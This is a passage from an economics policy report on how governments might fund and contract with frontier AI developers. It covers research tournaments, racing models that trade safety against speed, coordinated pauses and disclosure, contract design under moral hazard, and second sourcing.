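So far, funding a second attempt has not reduced the funding for the first. With a fixed budget of 200, however, a government has to choose between giving one developer 200 and giving two developers 100 each. If the two have independent 50% chances of success, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If a single developer with the full budget would succeed 80% of the time, and success is worth 1,000, funding one developer is better, with a net value of 600 compared with 550 for funding two.

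Common causes of failure strengthen the case for a single developer. With the 30% common cause, at least one of the two smaller projects succeeds 64.3% of the time, so one large project is the better choice if its chance of success is higher than that. But its chance can't reach 80% unless the extra money also helps it overcome the common cause.

Halving a developer's computing power reduces performance less when returns to compute diminish quickly. In the formula that Jensen and colleagues use, performance grows with compute raised to the power β. Half the compute gives 71% of the performance if β is 0.5, but 93% if β is 0.1, in which case the government loses little by splitting compute between two developers. The loss can be much more abrupt when a system has to meet a fixed target. If that takes compute costing 120, two developers with 100 each to spend are certain to fail, however different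 their ideas are.

Moonshot AI was short of computing power in July 2026, but by December it wasn't far behind the best closed models. This is only indirect evidence that a leader could have reached that level first with half its resources, because followers can learn from what leaders have already done.

The assumption of a fixed budget also fits some policies better than others. A public project that starts from nothing may well need all the money in one place. Private developers already have data centres, so dividing a modest subsidy between two of them leaves each with only slightly less computing power than if it had received the whole subsidy. The case for concentrating money is therefore much stronger when a government funds a new state developer than when it gives grants to existing ones.

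Teams that share their results can recover part of what they lose by splitting. Scherer notes that learning between projects strengthens the case for running them in parallel. However, teams that see each other's early results may settle on the same method and then fail for the same reason.

### Why do tournament models recommend two contestants?

In a research tournament, a buyer sets a prize and a deadline and rewards the best result submitted. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) presents this as a way to contract for research when the buyer can't observe how hard researchers work and a court can't verify how good their results are. The prize has to go to somebody, so the buyer saves nothing by pretending that all the results are poor.

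Taylor argued against free entry because contestants try less hard when they have more rivals. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that two contestants are best in a large class of tournaments, so it matters which two are chosen. Ordinary auctions for the places generally fail to select the best-qualified contestants, so Fullerton and McAfee designed an auction that does. In Che and Gale's (2003) *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, the buyer also invites two suppliers, but they develop their products first and then bid the prizes they want. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap that supplier.

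*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that two finalists and a single prize are best for a sponsor that wants the highest effort from any one contestant and can rank the applicants' ability beforehand. In the model, effort alone decides who wins, so a third finalist can't win by having a better idea. This is a serious omission when the only reason to add a third team is that it might try a different approach.

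*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) does include luck. Each contestant pays for one try at a time and, after seeing the result, decides whether to keep it or try again. With no limit on tries, contestants accept worse results when there are more of them. If the prize is 100 and each try costs 5, each of two contestants keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 10% of possible results, while each of four stops once it reaches the top 20%. Total spending averages 100 either way, but two contestants do slightly better, with an average winning result at about the 97th percentile, compared with the 96th for four.

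When tries are limited, adding contestants can make each one more demanding. Suppose each contestant gets two tries, may go back to the first result, and pays 1% of the prize for each try. With two contestants, each stops after the first try if the result is in the top 10%, but with three, each stops only if it is in the top 8%, because a merely good result is less likely to win against two rivals. Taylor had claimed that a larger field always makes contestants less demanding, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace this claim to a missing term in the derivation. A larger field does have that effect when tries are expensive. If each try costs a quarter of the prize, adding a third contestant lowers everyone's standard for stopping from the top 60% to the top 70%.

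When each contestant can make only a few attempts, a field larger than two is best if a few results are far better than all the others. This may well describe frontier AI, since a developer can probably afford only a few full-scale training runs before a deadline. The recommendation of two also assumes, as in Che and Gale's model, that suppliers can't profit by selling their innovation to anyone but the buyer, whereas a developer with a successful AI model can sell it worldwide. If that market is worth far more than the government's prize, adding a contestant will hardly change how hard anybody works.

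### Evidence from programming contests

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested these ideas with data on 9,661 groups from TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. TopCoder divided the entrants for each problem into groups, usually of 15 to 20 people. The groups varied in size partly because some people signed up but didn't take part. This let the researchers compare larger and smaller groups working on the same problem, while allowing for differences in skill.

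Each additional competitor lowered the group's average score, typically 283, by about 4.6 points. The researchers attribute this to competitors trying less hard, though they couldn't observe effort directly. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The extra entrants evidently made up for most of the lost effort by giving the group more chances at an excellent solution.

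The effect of adding a competitor depended heavily on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to one field, such as simple mathematics, and had a standard solution method. On these, adding a competitor lowered the best score by about 5.5 points. Problems that combined several fields had no standard method, and on these, adding a competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points, even though the average score still fell.

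This supports Nelson's argument that uncertainty makes extra attempts worthwhile. It is weaker evidence on how many frontier developers to fund, because the comparison is mostly between 15 competitors and 20, not between one and two. The programmers also risked only a few hours of their time, often without a cash prize.

In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 755 software contests and found that most participants did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. If the same is true of AI companies, a government that invites only strong developers has less reason to worry that adding a third or fourth will discourage the others.

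### Starting with several and finishing with few

A government can fund several small attempts and compare them before deciding how many teams to keep, then concentrate its money on the best, as South Korea does in its programme for national AI models. Nelson's fighter prototypes work the same way, and so does much industrial research. Scherer recounts that DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five of them further.

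In the example where success is worth 1,000, suppose each attempt costs 100, of which the first 20 pays for a pilot. Half the pilots look promising. A promising approach succeeds 80% of the time and an unpromising one 20% of the time, so an attempt still has a 50% chance of success before its pilot. After four pilots, the government can either finish just one approach or finish two whenever at least two look promising.

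| Plan | Average cost | Chance of success | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three full attempts | 300 | 87.5% | 575 |
| Four pilots, finish one | 160 | 76.3% | 602.5 |
| Four pilots, finish up to two | 215 | 87.3% | 657.5 |

The last plan succeeds almost as often as three full attempts and costs 85 less on average. It could do better still if the finalists spent the savings on more compute.

This depends on the pilots being informative. If promising approaches succeeded only 60% of the time and unpromising ones 40%, four pilots followed by one full attempt would be worth 427.5, well below the value of three full attempts. A small model may not show how the same method would perform with a hundred times the compute, and no pilot would detect a common cause of failure that appears only at full scale. Early rankings can also be wrong. The perceived ranking of the Manhattan Project's five ways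 of producing bomb material changed several times between 1940 and 1943. A government that can't trust its pilots should make them larger or keep more than one finalist.

Eliminating teams also changes how hard the others work. Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, shows that contestants who survive the early rounds slacken unless the final prizes are large enough, because they have less left to gain. A government should therefore keep much of its prize money for the final round. According to Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026), in *Procuring New Ideas*, telling teams how they are doing can partly replace prize money. In their model, a sponsor who wants the most investment in new ideas should reveal nothing if the prize is large, the ranking if it is smaller, and the scores if it is smaller still. Their laboratory experiment supported the theory but also produced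 behaviour that it hadn't predicted. A government that wants variety has a further reason not to publish the scores, because they show trailing teams whose methods to copy.

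## What changes when developers cannot see their rivals' effort?

The sponsor of a tournament can choose whether contestants see each other's scores, but developers in an open race mostly have to guess what their rivals are doing. A rival can hide how capable it is, how hard it is working, and whether it has stopped. A government that gets developers to reveal one of these doesn't necessarily learn the others. More openness also isn't always safer.

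Hidden effort makes no difference by itself if all developers choose their effort once and at the same time, since none of them can see the others' choices before making their own. In Naudé and Dimitri's contest, each team works out the other's effort from abilities and costs that both teams know. Secrecy matters when abilities are private, because teams can then misjudge each other's effort. It also matters when the race unfolds over time, because a developer can respond only to what it has seen.

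### What does a wrong guess cost?

In the earlier example, the two teams' highest possible chances of success are 0.4 and 0.3, each unit of effort costs 0.005 of the prize, and the difficulty is 20. In equilibrium, team 1 invests 60 and team 2 stays out. Suppose team 1 invests 60, expecting team 2 to stay out, but team 2 wrongly believes that team 1 will invest only 20. Team 2 breaks even when the teams' total effort is 40, so it invests the remaining 20.

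Team 1 now wins with a probability of 0.4 × 60/100, or 24%. It has spent 0.30 of the prize, so it loses 0.06 on average. Team 2 wins 6% of the time and has spent 0.10, so it loses 0.04 on average. The public gains nothing from the extra spending, because the chance that somebody succeeds is still 30%, as it was with team 1 alone. Team 2 adds 6 percentage points to that chance but lowers team 1's from 30% to 24%.

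The opposite mistake, overestimating a rival, slows the race. If team 1 expects an effort of 40 from team 2, it invests only 20. If team 2 then stays out because it correctly expects team 1 to be stronger, the chance of success falls to 20%, and team 1 makes an average profit of 0.10. So in this model secrecy can cause too much research or too little, depending on how the teams misjudge each other. But the main worry about secrecy is that frightened developers will cut corners on safety.

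### Is it safer not to know who is ahead?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how knowledge of capabilities affects safety. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and has a 1 − s chance of causing a disaster. When μ is low, cutting corners therefore helps a team more than skill does.

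A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth es to the team, which makes the gain εes/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The two balance when

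s = μ ÷ (en)

If each team knows only its own capability, x, its equilibrium safety level is x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

If all information is public, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The second team can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's safety level, s, minus Δ, and this isn't worth the risk if s is Δ/e or lower. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a margin of 1, it can take every precaution.

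The table shows the average chance of disaster that these formulas give in three settings.

| Setting | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

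Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always safest. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the first setting, but more dangerous when skill matters a lot. More teams usually mean more danger, which supports commissioning from a single supplier if that actually reduces the number of teams. In the last setting, however, five teams with private knowledge are safer than two, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

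In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which methods would work. That is no longer realistic, because developers now test their own models constantly and can buy access to most of their rivals'. The practical choice is now between developers knowing only their own models' capabilities and also knowing their rivals'.

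### When does public knowledge help?

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins, so the smallest advantage decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. Two states compete, and k is a state's capability minus its safety level. State 1's chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) ÷ (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how much a small lead raises a developer's chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if m is 2, and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

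When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Public knowledge, where states know each other's capabilities, was more dangerous than private knowledge, where each knows only its own, when m was above 6, and safer when m was lower. Two states that know they are level are tempted to cut corners only if a small lead is likely to win. When luck matters more, they quickly become more careful. A state that knows only that its own capability is low has less reason to change, because it still expects to be behind. Knowing neither side's capability was never more dangerous than private knowledge.

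Four historical cases illustrate the theory. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US built them rapidly. By 1961 the US had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The Soviet Union might have prevented much of this buildup by credibly revealing its position. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the US that it had a close rival and set off the space race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not provoke a race, while many states that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

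These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are a weak test of the theory because Emery-Xu and colleagues also used it to interpret them. The atomic bomb fits the model more closely than the missile buildup does, since building more missiles is not the same as neglecting safety. Early estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Once the US was confident that a bomb would work, it spent far more and pressed ahead despite a physicist's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

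Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a technology's development, and secrecy is safer near the end. It's hard to say which stage frontier AI is in. Developers overtake one another often, which suggests a small lead matters little. But if AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and publishing an exact ranking of developers might then be dangerous.

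### How do you know that a rival has stopped?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what makes such coordination difficult.

Their model has two firms that advance at a constant speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The leading technology creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

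Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. There is a point at which, if one of two level firms stopped, the other would want to stop too, because the hazard outweighs the extra profit from continuing. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will follow. Both prefer that to racing on, so the race never passes this point. It does continue at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never started.

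These limits can be far apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with time measured in years, the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and rises by about 49% a year. A firm level with its rival can raise its profit at a rate of 0.8 a year by continuing. The hazard reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years, so with perfect observation the race may last that long but no longer, and the chance of disaster by then is 78%. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after 1.9 years, when the chance of disaster is 44%.

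If news of a stop arrives late, the first firm to stop loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. With faster news, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may go past the earlier limit. When detection is fast, the overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay. A firm that holds out gains an advantage only until its rival notices, and both lose by continuing.

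In another of their examples, the hazard is 1 a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, and the discount rate is 10%. Each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit if both stop now, 1.18 times if both race forever, and only 0.74 times if it stops and its rival never does. Each firm would gain by stopping first if the average delay were less than 15 years. So slow news would hardly be an obstacle to stopping such a dangerous technology if each firm were sure that the other would follow.

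### Why can faster detection make matters worse?

Firms may not be sure of that. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational and so might stop. The same example, with an average delay of two years, has three zones.

- If trust is below 8.7%, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms may both stop immediately or may race forever. Both outcomes are equilibria.
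- Above 17.4%, racing forever becomes less likely as trust rises. If trust is 50%, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, neither firm would stop unless trust were at least 38%. A developer that thinks the danger is smaller needs more confidence in its rivals before it will risk falling behind.

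Firms can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news helps the firm that stops first, because its rival learns of the stop sooner. But it makes an agreed stop harder. Each firm is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when the proof will arrive soon.

Suppose trust is 8.3%. If news of a rival's effort takes 30 months on average to arrive, rational firms can still stop together. If it takes 12 months, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but neither is willing to stop first, so both race forever. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, though the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 90%. Even with immediate news, that chance could be 30%. In this example, a government that cut the delay from 30 months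 to 12 would make disaster certain.

This happens only in a fairly narrow range of trust. The model also assumes that stopping is permanent, but a real developer can restart its training runs. An existing system may also stay dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case, a high hazard may not end the race unless it is also rising.

### Can developers slow down while hiding their newest models?

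Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop both of these assumptions. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, and can pause and restart. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed rate g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the safe level, and the risk continues there even during a pause. The firms can race at top speed or develop at the rate the safe level rises.

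Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is constant above the safe level, keeping pace can be an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is also an equilibrium unless the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

As an example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.9 a year, the discount rate is 20%, and g is 0.5. A year of progress at top speed multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7, while a year of its rival's progress cuts it by 59%. Below a hazard of 0.05 a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. From 0.05 to 0.5, they may either race or keep to the safe pace, and above 0.5 only the safe pace is stable. At a hazard of 0.1, keeping to the safe pace is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm, while racing is worth only 5. Both firms prefer the safe pace, but a firm that expects its rival to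 race will race too.

In the analysis so far, each firm can see the other's capability. In practice, developers use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between development and deployment, during which rivals can't see the new model. This lets a firm speed up in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts to race, the firm has a lead the rival can't close.

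In the example, speeding up in secret is worth 6.2 years of profit if the lag is six months, less than the 6.7 from keeping the safe pace. If the lag is a year, speeding up is worth 7.6, so firms no longer keep the safe pace. They can keep it only if the lag is no longer than about eight months. This limit matters only for hazards between 0.05 and 0.5. Below that range, firms race even without a lag, and above it they can keep a safe pace with any lag. Racing remains a possible equilibrium however short the lag is, so disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

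Faster safety research lengthens the tolerable lag. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lag grows from eight months to almost four years, because developers then give up much less growth to keep pace with safety. The model leaves out the cost of this research, but the result suggests that a government could make a slowdown more stable by funding it as well as by demanding disclosure.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. They mention METR, an organisation that tests AI models and has assessed the risks from developers' internal use of them. This suggestion is compatible with Armstrong's warning about information because his teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use information to learn whom they have to beat but have no chance to reward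 restraint. When developers can respond to each other over time, seeing a rival slow down gives them a reason to do the same.

### Should a sponsor reveal who has succeeded?

A government that runs its own contest can decide what the contestants learn. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, consider a sponsor who wants one success and doesn't know whether the innovation is possible. They show that announcing nothing until the end and dividing the prize equally among all who succeed can be better than the obvious design, which announces the first success immediately and gives that team the whole prize.

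Suppose there is a 50% chance that the innovation is possible. Two teams can each make one attempt in each of two periods. If the innovation is possible, an attempt succeeds half the time. The prize is 100 and an attempt costs 9. If the sponsor announces every success and the first team to succeed gets the whole prize, both teams try in the first period. If both fail, each can tell from the lack of an announcement that the other failed too, and now thinks there is only a 20% chance that the innovation is possible. Another attempt would earn 7.5 on average, less than it costs, so both teams stop. The overall chance of success is 37.5%.

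If the sponsor stays silent and splits the prize, a team that has failed doesn't know whether its rival succeeded. If the rival did, the innovation is possible and half the prize is still available. A second attempt is now worth 10.4 on average, so both teams try again, and the overall chance of success rises to 46.9%. Neither change has this effect alone. Silence alone lowers the value of a second attempt to 6.3, because a rival may already have taken the whole prize, and sharing alone leaves it at 7.5.

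In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) look for the contest design that produces the most total effort. In that design, the sponsor gives no feedback at first, then reveals each success immediately. Teams that succeed early get a better chance of winning the prize.

Evidence from real contests favours letting competitors see each other's progress, at least when the sponsor wants more effort. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. The average contest had 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. All the contests had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall estimated a model of how teams decide whether to continue and used it to calculate what would happen without the leaderboard. By their estimate, the leaderboard increased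 submissions by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%.

This comparison depends on the model, but Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment with 44 student contests, showing a leaderboard in a randomly chosen half. The leaderboard again increased the number of submissions and the best score. In the Kaggle data, it helped most where submissions were costly relative to the prize and where strong teams' scores varied a lot.

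These findings are compatible with those of Halac and colleagues, because every Kaggle team knows that a better prediction is possible. A rival's failure is therefore less discouraging than it would be if the whole project might be impossible. The two designs also suit different purposes. A government that doubts whether a difficult safety method can work might do well to keep interim results secret and reward everyone who succeeds. For general capabilities, public rankings of AI models already serve as something like a leaderboard. If these rankings affect developers as leaderboards affect Kaggle teams, they make developers work harder, which is a drawback for a government that wants to slow the race.

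### Does buying one system remove the hidden rivals?

A government that commissions a system from one supplier can learn a good deal about that supplier, but it learns nothing new about other developers. The purchase ends the uncertainty about rivals only if developers without public funding or in other countries don't matter. At present they clearly do, since private investors fund most frontier AI and Chinese developers are only months behind.

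A contract may still correct some mistakes about a rival's effort. In the contest with two teams, team 2 lost money because it expected too little effort from team 1. If the government announced a contract that credibly committed team 1 to an effort of 60, team 2 would stay out. But in a race where a small lead is decisive, a close rival could cut corners after learning that another developer has received a large contract.

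Subsidies can reach more developers than procurement can, and the government can require recipients to report. Suppose a developer has four rivals, will slow down only if all of them do, and thinks each is 90% likely to keep to an agreed pace. If the chances are independent, there is a 66% chance that all four will. If one of the four is a government supplier whose reports prove that it is complying, this rises to 73%. If the government subsidises three of them and all three prove the same, it rises to 90%, with the remaining doubt due to the one that doesn't report.

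A government that wants reports to support a slowdown should probably ask for them often. In the example with a tolerable lag of eight months, quarterly reports would be frequent enough even if each took a month to prepare. Annual reports would not, because a developer could speed up just after one report and stay undetected for a year. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that if trust is very low, annual reports could even be worse than less frequent ones.

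The government also has to decide who sees developers' reports. The models support telling rivals quickly whether a developer is keeping to the agreed pace, but being careful about revealing exactly how close the leaders are. Developers could send detailed reports to the government or an independent evaluator, which would publish only whether each developer is within the limit. Nobody seems to have modelled this arrangement, and close rivals might still infer a lot from a developer's sudden breach.

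Reports can show how much computing power a developer used, which training runs it started or paused, how its unreleased models scored on agreed tests, and what share of its resources went to safety. If the government provides the computing power, it can check some of this against its own records. Reports reveal much less about new research ideas, computing power from other suppliers, or abilities the tests missed. A report that a training run has stopped doesn't show whether the developer will soon restart it. How much of this a government can verify depends on its contracts and access.

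The developers that most need watching may refuse a subsidy. In the earlier example, with a one-year lag, speeding up in secret is worth 0.9 years of profit more than keeping pace. A developer planning to do so would turn down any subsidy worth less than that if accepting it meant being found out. Rivals might find the refusal suspicious, but they couldn't be sure of the reason, because an honest developer might also refuse in order to protect its trade secrets.

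## What can a government check and write into a contract?

A government that pays an AI developer can't verify everything the developer does, so the developer may put its own interests ahead of the government's. Economists call this problem moral hazard. An official may be sure that the developer has moved its best engineers to another project, but the government can withhold money only for a failing it could prove in court.

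Suppose a supplier would normally spend 100 on building a system. Careful management would save 20, but would take extra effort that the supplier values at 5 and can't bill for. Extra safety testing would add 15 to the bill and prevent harm to the public worth 40. The testing is worth only 6 to the supplier, which would avoid some embarrassment. The buyer sees the final bill but can't tell whether the supplier managed the work carefully or did the extra testing.

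If the government repays all costs, the supplier runs the tests because they cost it nothing, but it has no reason to economise. Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps whatever it saves, so it economises, but it also skips the tests because they would cost it 15 for a benefit of 6.

Repaying part of the costs can solve both problems. If the government repays 70%, the supplier keeps 6 of the 20 it saves, which is enough to justify the effort, and pays 4.5 for testing that gains it 6. Any share between 60% and 75% works. But if the testing were worth only 3 to the supplier, the government would have to repay more than 80% to get the tests and less than 75% to get the savings, so no share would achieve both. The government would then have to observe the testing itself.

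### What each kind of contract leaves to verify

| Arrangement | What the government must verify | What the supplier can gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement | That the costs were real and belonged to this project | Billing other work to the project, and not economising |
| Fixed price | That the finished system meets the specification | Saving on anything the specification leaves out |
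| Milestone payments | That the supplier has reached each stage | Meeting the stage tests while putting off the hard problems |
| Prize | That an entry meets the target, or which entry is best | Neglecting anything the judges don't measure |
| Input subsidy | That the money or computing power went where it should | Moving its own resources elsewhere |

Checking costs is harder for AI than for a warship, because a developer uses the same data centres and staff for many models. If a developer spends $1 billion on computing power and bills 15% of it to a government project that used 10%, the government overpays by $50 million.

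Milestones limit what the government can lose. If it pays 20% of the price after each of five stages, a project that collapses during the third stage costs it 40% of the price rather than all of it. But the supplier's remaining payments must exceed its remaining costs, or it will do better by walking away. This is a reason to hold back a large final payment when the last stage is the most expensive, as a full-scale training run usually is.

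Input subsidies are hard to check because resources are interchangeable. A government can give a developer computing time for safety research and confirm from its own records that the developer used it for that, but the developer may move the same amount of its own computing power from safety to other work. To rule this out, the government would need to know what the developer would have done without the subsidy, which no audit can show. According to *Push or pull?*, research on innovation under moral hazard has largely dealt with "pull" programmes, which reward results, rather than input subsidies.

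The officials who check a supplier's work have their own incentives, which is why Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, studied the contracting agencies as well as the contractors. An official who chose a supplier may be reluctant to report that it has missed a milestone.

### A cash prize or the next contract?

A buyer that can't verify effort can still reward results, either with cash or with the contract to put the innovation into use. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2021) finds that the contract should usually come first. The more common view is that cash is better, because the best inventor may not be the cheapest firm to carry out the project.

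In the main model, an innovator makes an effort that the buyer can't see, and more effort makes a valuable project more likely. Everyone can then verify the project's value. Several firms, including the innovator, could carry it out, but only each firm knows its own cost. If the buyer also knew the costs, it could pay the contract winner exactly what the work cost, so winning would bring no profit and only cash could reward the innovator. When costs are private, the winner makes a profit, and the buyer can steer that profit towards an innovator with a valuable project.

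A simplified auction shows why a small bid preference is a cheap way to reward an innovator. The innovator and a rival each have costs that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The lower bidder wins and is paid the highest bid, up to 100, that would still have won, so both firms may as well bid their true costs. If the buyer treats the innovator's bid as 10 lower than it is, the innovator's expected profit rises by 5.0, from 16.7 to 21.7, but the buyer's expected payment rises by only 0.9. An equally valuable cash prize would cost the buyer 5.0. Most of the difference comes out of the rival's profit. The more expensive firm sometimes gets the work, but with a small preference this happens only when the two costs are close. As the preference grows, these mistakes become more frequent and more expensive, and beyond about 33 any further reward is cheaper in cash.

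The same logic justifies handicapping an innovator whose project is poor, because a poor project suggests low effort. Che and colleagues give an example with one rival, presented here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Value of the innovation | Highest cost accepted from the innovator | Highest cost accepted from the rival | Cash prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 10 | None |
| 70 | 46 | 35 | None |
| 95 | 95 | 47.5 | About 23 |

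The buyer should pay a cash prize only for the most valuable projects, above about 92 in this example, once the contract can provide no more incentive. If several firms innovate, the buyer should never split a cash prize between them. If nobody can verify the project's value, the buyer can't make the preference depend on it, and should commit to favouring the innovator whenever the project goes ahead. Chile and South Korea do something similar by giving firms that propose projects extra points when they bid for the work.

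For AI, the follow-on contract might be to run a model for the government and adapt it to particular agencies. The theory assumes that other firms could do this work, which they can't if the developer keeps the weights to itself. In that case, the buyer could still favour a good model by accepting a higher price, but it couldn't take the reward out of a rival's profit. The government's contract must also be large enough to matter to a company with customers worldwide. A contract for a specialised defence system may meet that condition, but one for a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't.

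Defence departments have long rewarded innovation through later contracts. In *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, Rogerson (1989) argued that defence procurement rules create prizes by letting firms earn more than a normal return on production. If two firms each have an even chance of winning a production contract that brings a profit of 200, each may spend up to 100 of its own money on a better design. The government can choose the design it prefers without checking how hard either firm worked. Rogerson estimated the value of these prizes from stock-market data for twelve major aerospace projects and found them to be large. His estimates reflect what investors expected firms to earn, so they are only indirect evidence that the prizes led firms to do more research.

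In *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (1992), Rogerson noted that the US Department of Defense often buys from a single source, so it must set a price from the cost it expects. He argued that the "profit" allowed in that price consists of several components, each with a different economic function. If he is right, an official who cuts production profits to protect taxpayers also cuts the reward for the next innovation. This is hard to avoid because an overcharge and a reward for innovation both appear as a high margin.

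### Keeping the winner's price down

Once a supplier has the contract, it gains an advantage over its competitors because its costs fall with experience and the buyer's staff and equipment adapt to its product. This locks the buyer in, so the supplier can raise its price almost to the point where switching would be worthwhile.

*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) analyses a remedy from defence procurement in which the developer makes the first units under a contract, and then a second supplier bids against it for the rest. In the model, the developer knows its own costs better than the government does, and the government could buy a more expensive alternative system instead. The contracts that cost the government least induce the developer to reveal its costs, and production of the new system stops if they are high. The threat to stop is credible, presumably because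 the government can buy the alternative.

The savings from a second supplier depend on how much work is left. Suppose the government needs ten more units. The developer can make them for 60 each, and the alternative system costs 100, so a developer without competition can charge just under 100. A second supplier could make the same units for 75 each after the government spends 100 on the supplier's tools and training. The developer must then charge just under 75. The government saves about 25 on each unit, or about 250 in total, which leaves 150 after subtracting the 100 it spent. If it needed only three more units, it would save about 75, less than the 100 it spent.

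In this example the second supplier never makes anything and serves only to keep the price down. It also reduces the developer's profit, which Rogerson considers a prize for innovation, from 400 to 150. A government that plans to bring in a second supplier may therefore have to pay more for the original research.

A government can keep both suppliers in business by splitting the work, but each then gains less experience. Each may also bid high if it expects to get a share anyway. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* cites theory that splitting production gives bidders strong incentives to collude unless they are unsure of each other's costs, as they may be with a sophisticated technology in its early phases. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* models learning and the cost of entry, and finds that splitting lowers the expected cost in some cases. *The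 effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) provides some evidence that the threat of competition lowers prices. It examined five subsystems of the Sidewinder missile and found that the first supplier reduced its prices further once a second one arrived.

Strict second sourcing would mean having another company run the same model, which requires the weights and permission to use them. Published weights provide both automatically. With a closed model, the government would have to negotiate for both before signing, while several developers are still competing for the contract.

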